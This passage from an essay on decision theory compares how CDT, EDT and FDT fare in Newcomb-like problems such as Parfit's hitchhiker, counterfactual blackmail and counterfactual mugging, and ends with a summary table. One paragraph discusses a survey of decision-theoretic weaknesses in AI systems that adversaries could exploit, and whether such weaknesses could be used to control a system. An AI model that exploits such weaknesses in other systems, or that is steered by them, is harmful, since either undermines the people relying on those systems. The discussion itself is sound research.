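Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor is 99% accurate about her final choice, taking both boxes with her eyes open is worth $11,000 on average and taking one box blindfolded is worth $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look. A follower of CDT wouldn't pay for the blindfold once the predictor had acted, because covering her eyes can't change what is in the boxes.

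Under FDT she leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this with a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he honestly promises to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. If he follows CDT or EDT, he will keep the money once he is in the city, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and she leaves him to die. The problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how the stories are told.

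Soares and Fallenstein give a harsher example, Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher with an agent's source code has written a computer virus that would cost them both at least $150 million. He can release it and demand $100 million to stop it, but he will do so only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the agent at least $50 million less than refusing, so CDT and EDT both recommend paying. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would not have released it if he had been sure that the agent would refuse.

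An agent that follows CDT would rewrite itself to refuse to pay if it could do so before the researcher obtained its code. But in a version called Retro Blackmail, he already has a copy of the original code when the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself. The agent reasons that rewriting itself can't affect a prediction based on that copy. If it is sure that the virus is coming, being able to pay will save it $50 million, so it would spend $49 million to avoid a change that would commit it to refusing. Yet if the agent were going to make that change, the researcher would have predicted it from the original code and not released the virus.

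These cases favour theories under which agents choose whole policies, as in the version of FDT its authors prefer. But anyone who already faces the virus will lose something whatever they do, so paying at that point is not a voluntary loss.

### Does functional decision theory do better?

Schwarz thinks FDT gives absurd advice to people who are already in trouble. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He predicts who will pay with extremely high but not perfect reliability, and you are certain that nothing similar will happen again. According to Schwarz, you should refuse under FDT, because someone who refuses would probably not have met the blackmailer. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since the blackmailer is already at your door and you can't choose for him not to be there.

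How often FDT leads to this disaster depends on the blackmailer's error rate. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and he approaches 99% of those who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse. Payers then lose 99 cents on average and refusers lose $10,000, so FDT should recommend paying. Refusing becomes the better policy only if he approaches fewer than about one refuser in a million. Schwarz's objection therefore concerns a very rare event, but in that event FDT still recommends accepting ruin to save a dollar.

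A defender of FDT replied to Schwarz that the event is impossible if the blackmailer is infallible, and that otherwise it is so rare that FDT still does better overall. Schwarz accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he did not accept that this is the right test.

Another defender argued that you can't assume you are the real you, because the blackmailer predicts your choice by considering a hypothetical version of you, and if you decide to refuse, you are probably that version. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's argument would be stronger if the blackmailer ran a conscious simulation, as the predictor does in one of Neal's cases.

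Schwarz's other example, Procreation, has no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So under FDT he has children, although his choice can't affect whether he was born. A defender of FDT replied that the story leads to a regress, since the man's father, grandfather and every earlier ancestor must have had children for the same reason. The story may well be inconsistent if each man's choice is certain to match his father's. But Schwarz had in mind a correlation that is strong but not perfect, and he sees no sense in which followers of FDT do better in that version.

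Schwarz also objects, more technically, that FDT requires us to reason from mathematically false suppositions. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false claim. So if FDT really recommends one box and we suppose that it recommends two, we can infer that the opaque box is both empty and full. FDT needs some other way of reasoning from false mathematics, and he says that we have no good model of one.

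The word "voluntary" is harder to apply to theories that choose whole policies. In a problem from the *Achilles Heels* survey called counterfactual mugging, a predictor with the agent's source code tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10, provided he predicts that the agent would have paid him $1 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks for the $1. An agent that pays gains 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $1 = $4.50 on average, so before the toss, paying is part of a profitable plan. But once the coin has landed tails, the agent could keep the dollar, so paying it is a voluntary loss. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer is different because his purchase loses money on average whether it is judged in advance or at the moment of choice.

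Casper's survey collects these problems because they might expose a lasting weakness in even a highly intelligent AI system. Such a weakness would do little harm in ordinary situations but lead to obviously bad choices in rare, hostile ones, and the survey lists EDT and CDT among the candidates. Casper is cautious about using such weaknesses to control a system, because the system would have to obey the rules of the game instead of taking the money, and anyone able to enforce those rules could often get the same behaviour by offering a reward. Casper also warns that a real system need not follow any one decision theory consistently.

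Most of these predictors don't need the agent's code, since running it is only one way to make a good enough prediction, as the survey notes. The table below compares the cases by whether the predictor needs the code and by the kind of loss involved.

| Theory | Case | Voluntary loss or lower earnings? | Does the predictor need the agent's code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Adversarial Offer | Voluntary loss, on average | No, any edge over guessing is enough |
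| CDT | Newcomb's problem | Lower earnings | No |
| CDT | Retro Blackmail | Pays to stay open to blackmail, then has no option without a loss | Yes, the original code |
| CDT and EDT | Transparent boxes | Lower earnings | No |
| CDT and EDT | Counterfactual Blackmail | No option without a loss once the virus is out | No, though the researcher has it |
| EDT | Evidential Blackmail | Voluntary loss if judged by CDT, but not if judged by EDT | No, though the researcher has it |
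| EDT | Weatherson's coin game | Lower earnings | No |
| EDT | Conitzer's Sleeping Beauty bets | Voluntary loss, for certain | No predictor |
| FDT | Blackmail for $1 | Ruin when $1 would have prevented it | No |
| FDT | Procreation | Voluntary loss if judged by CDT | No predictor |
| FDT, choosing policies | Counterfactual mugging | Voluntary loss on tails, but a gain on average | No, though the predictor has it |
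| Any theory | Payment for using another theory | Lower earnings | Needs to know how the agent reasons |
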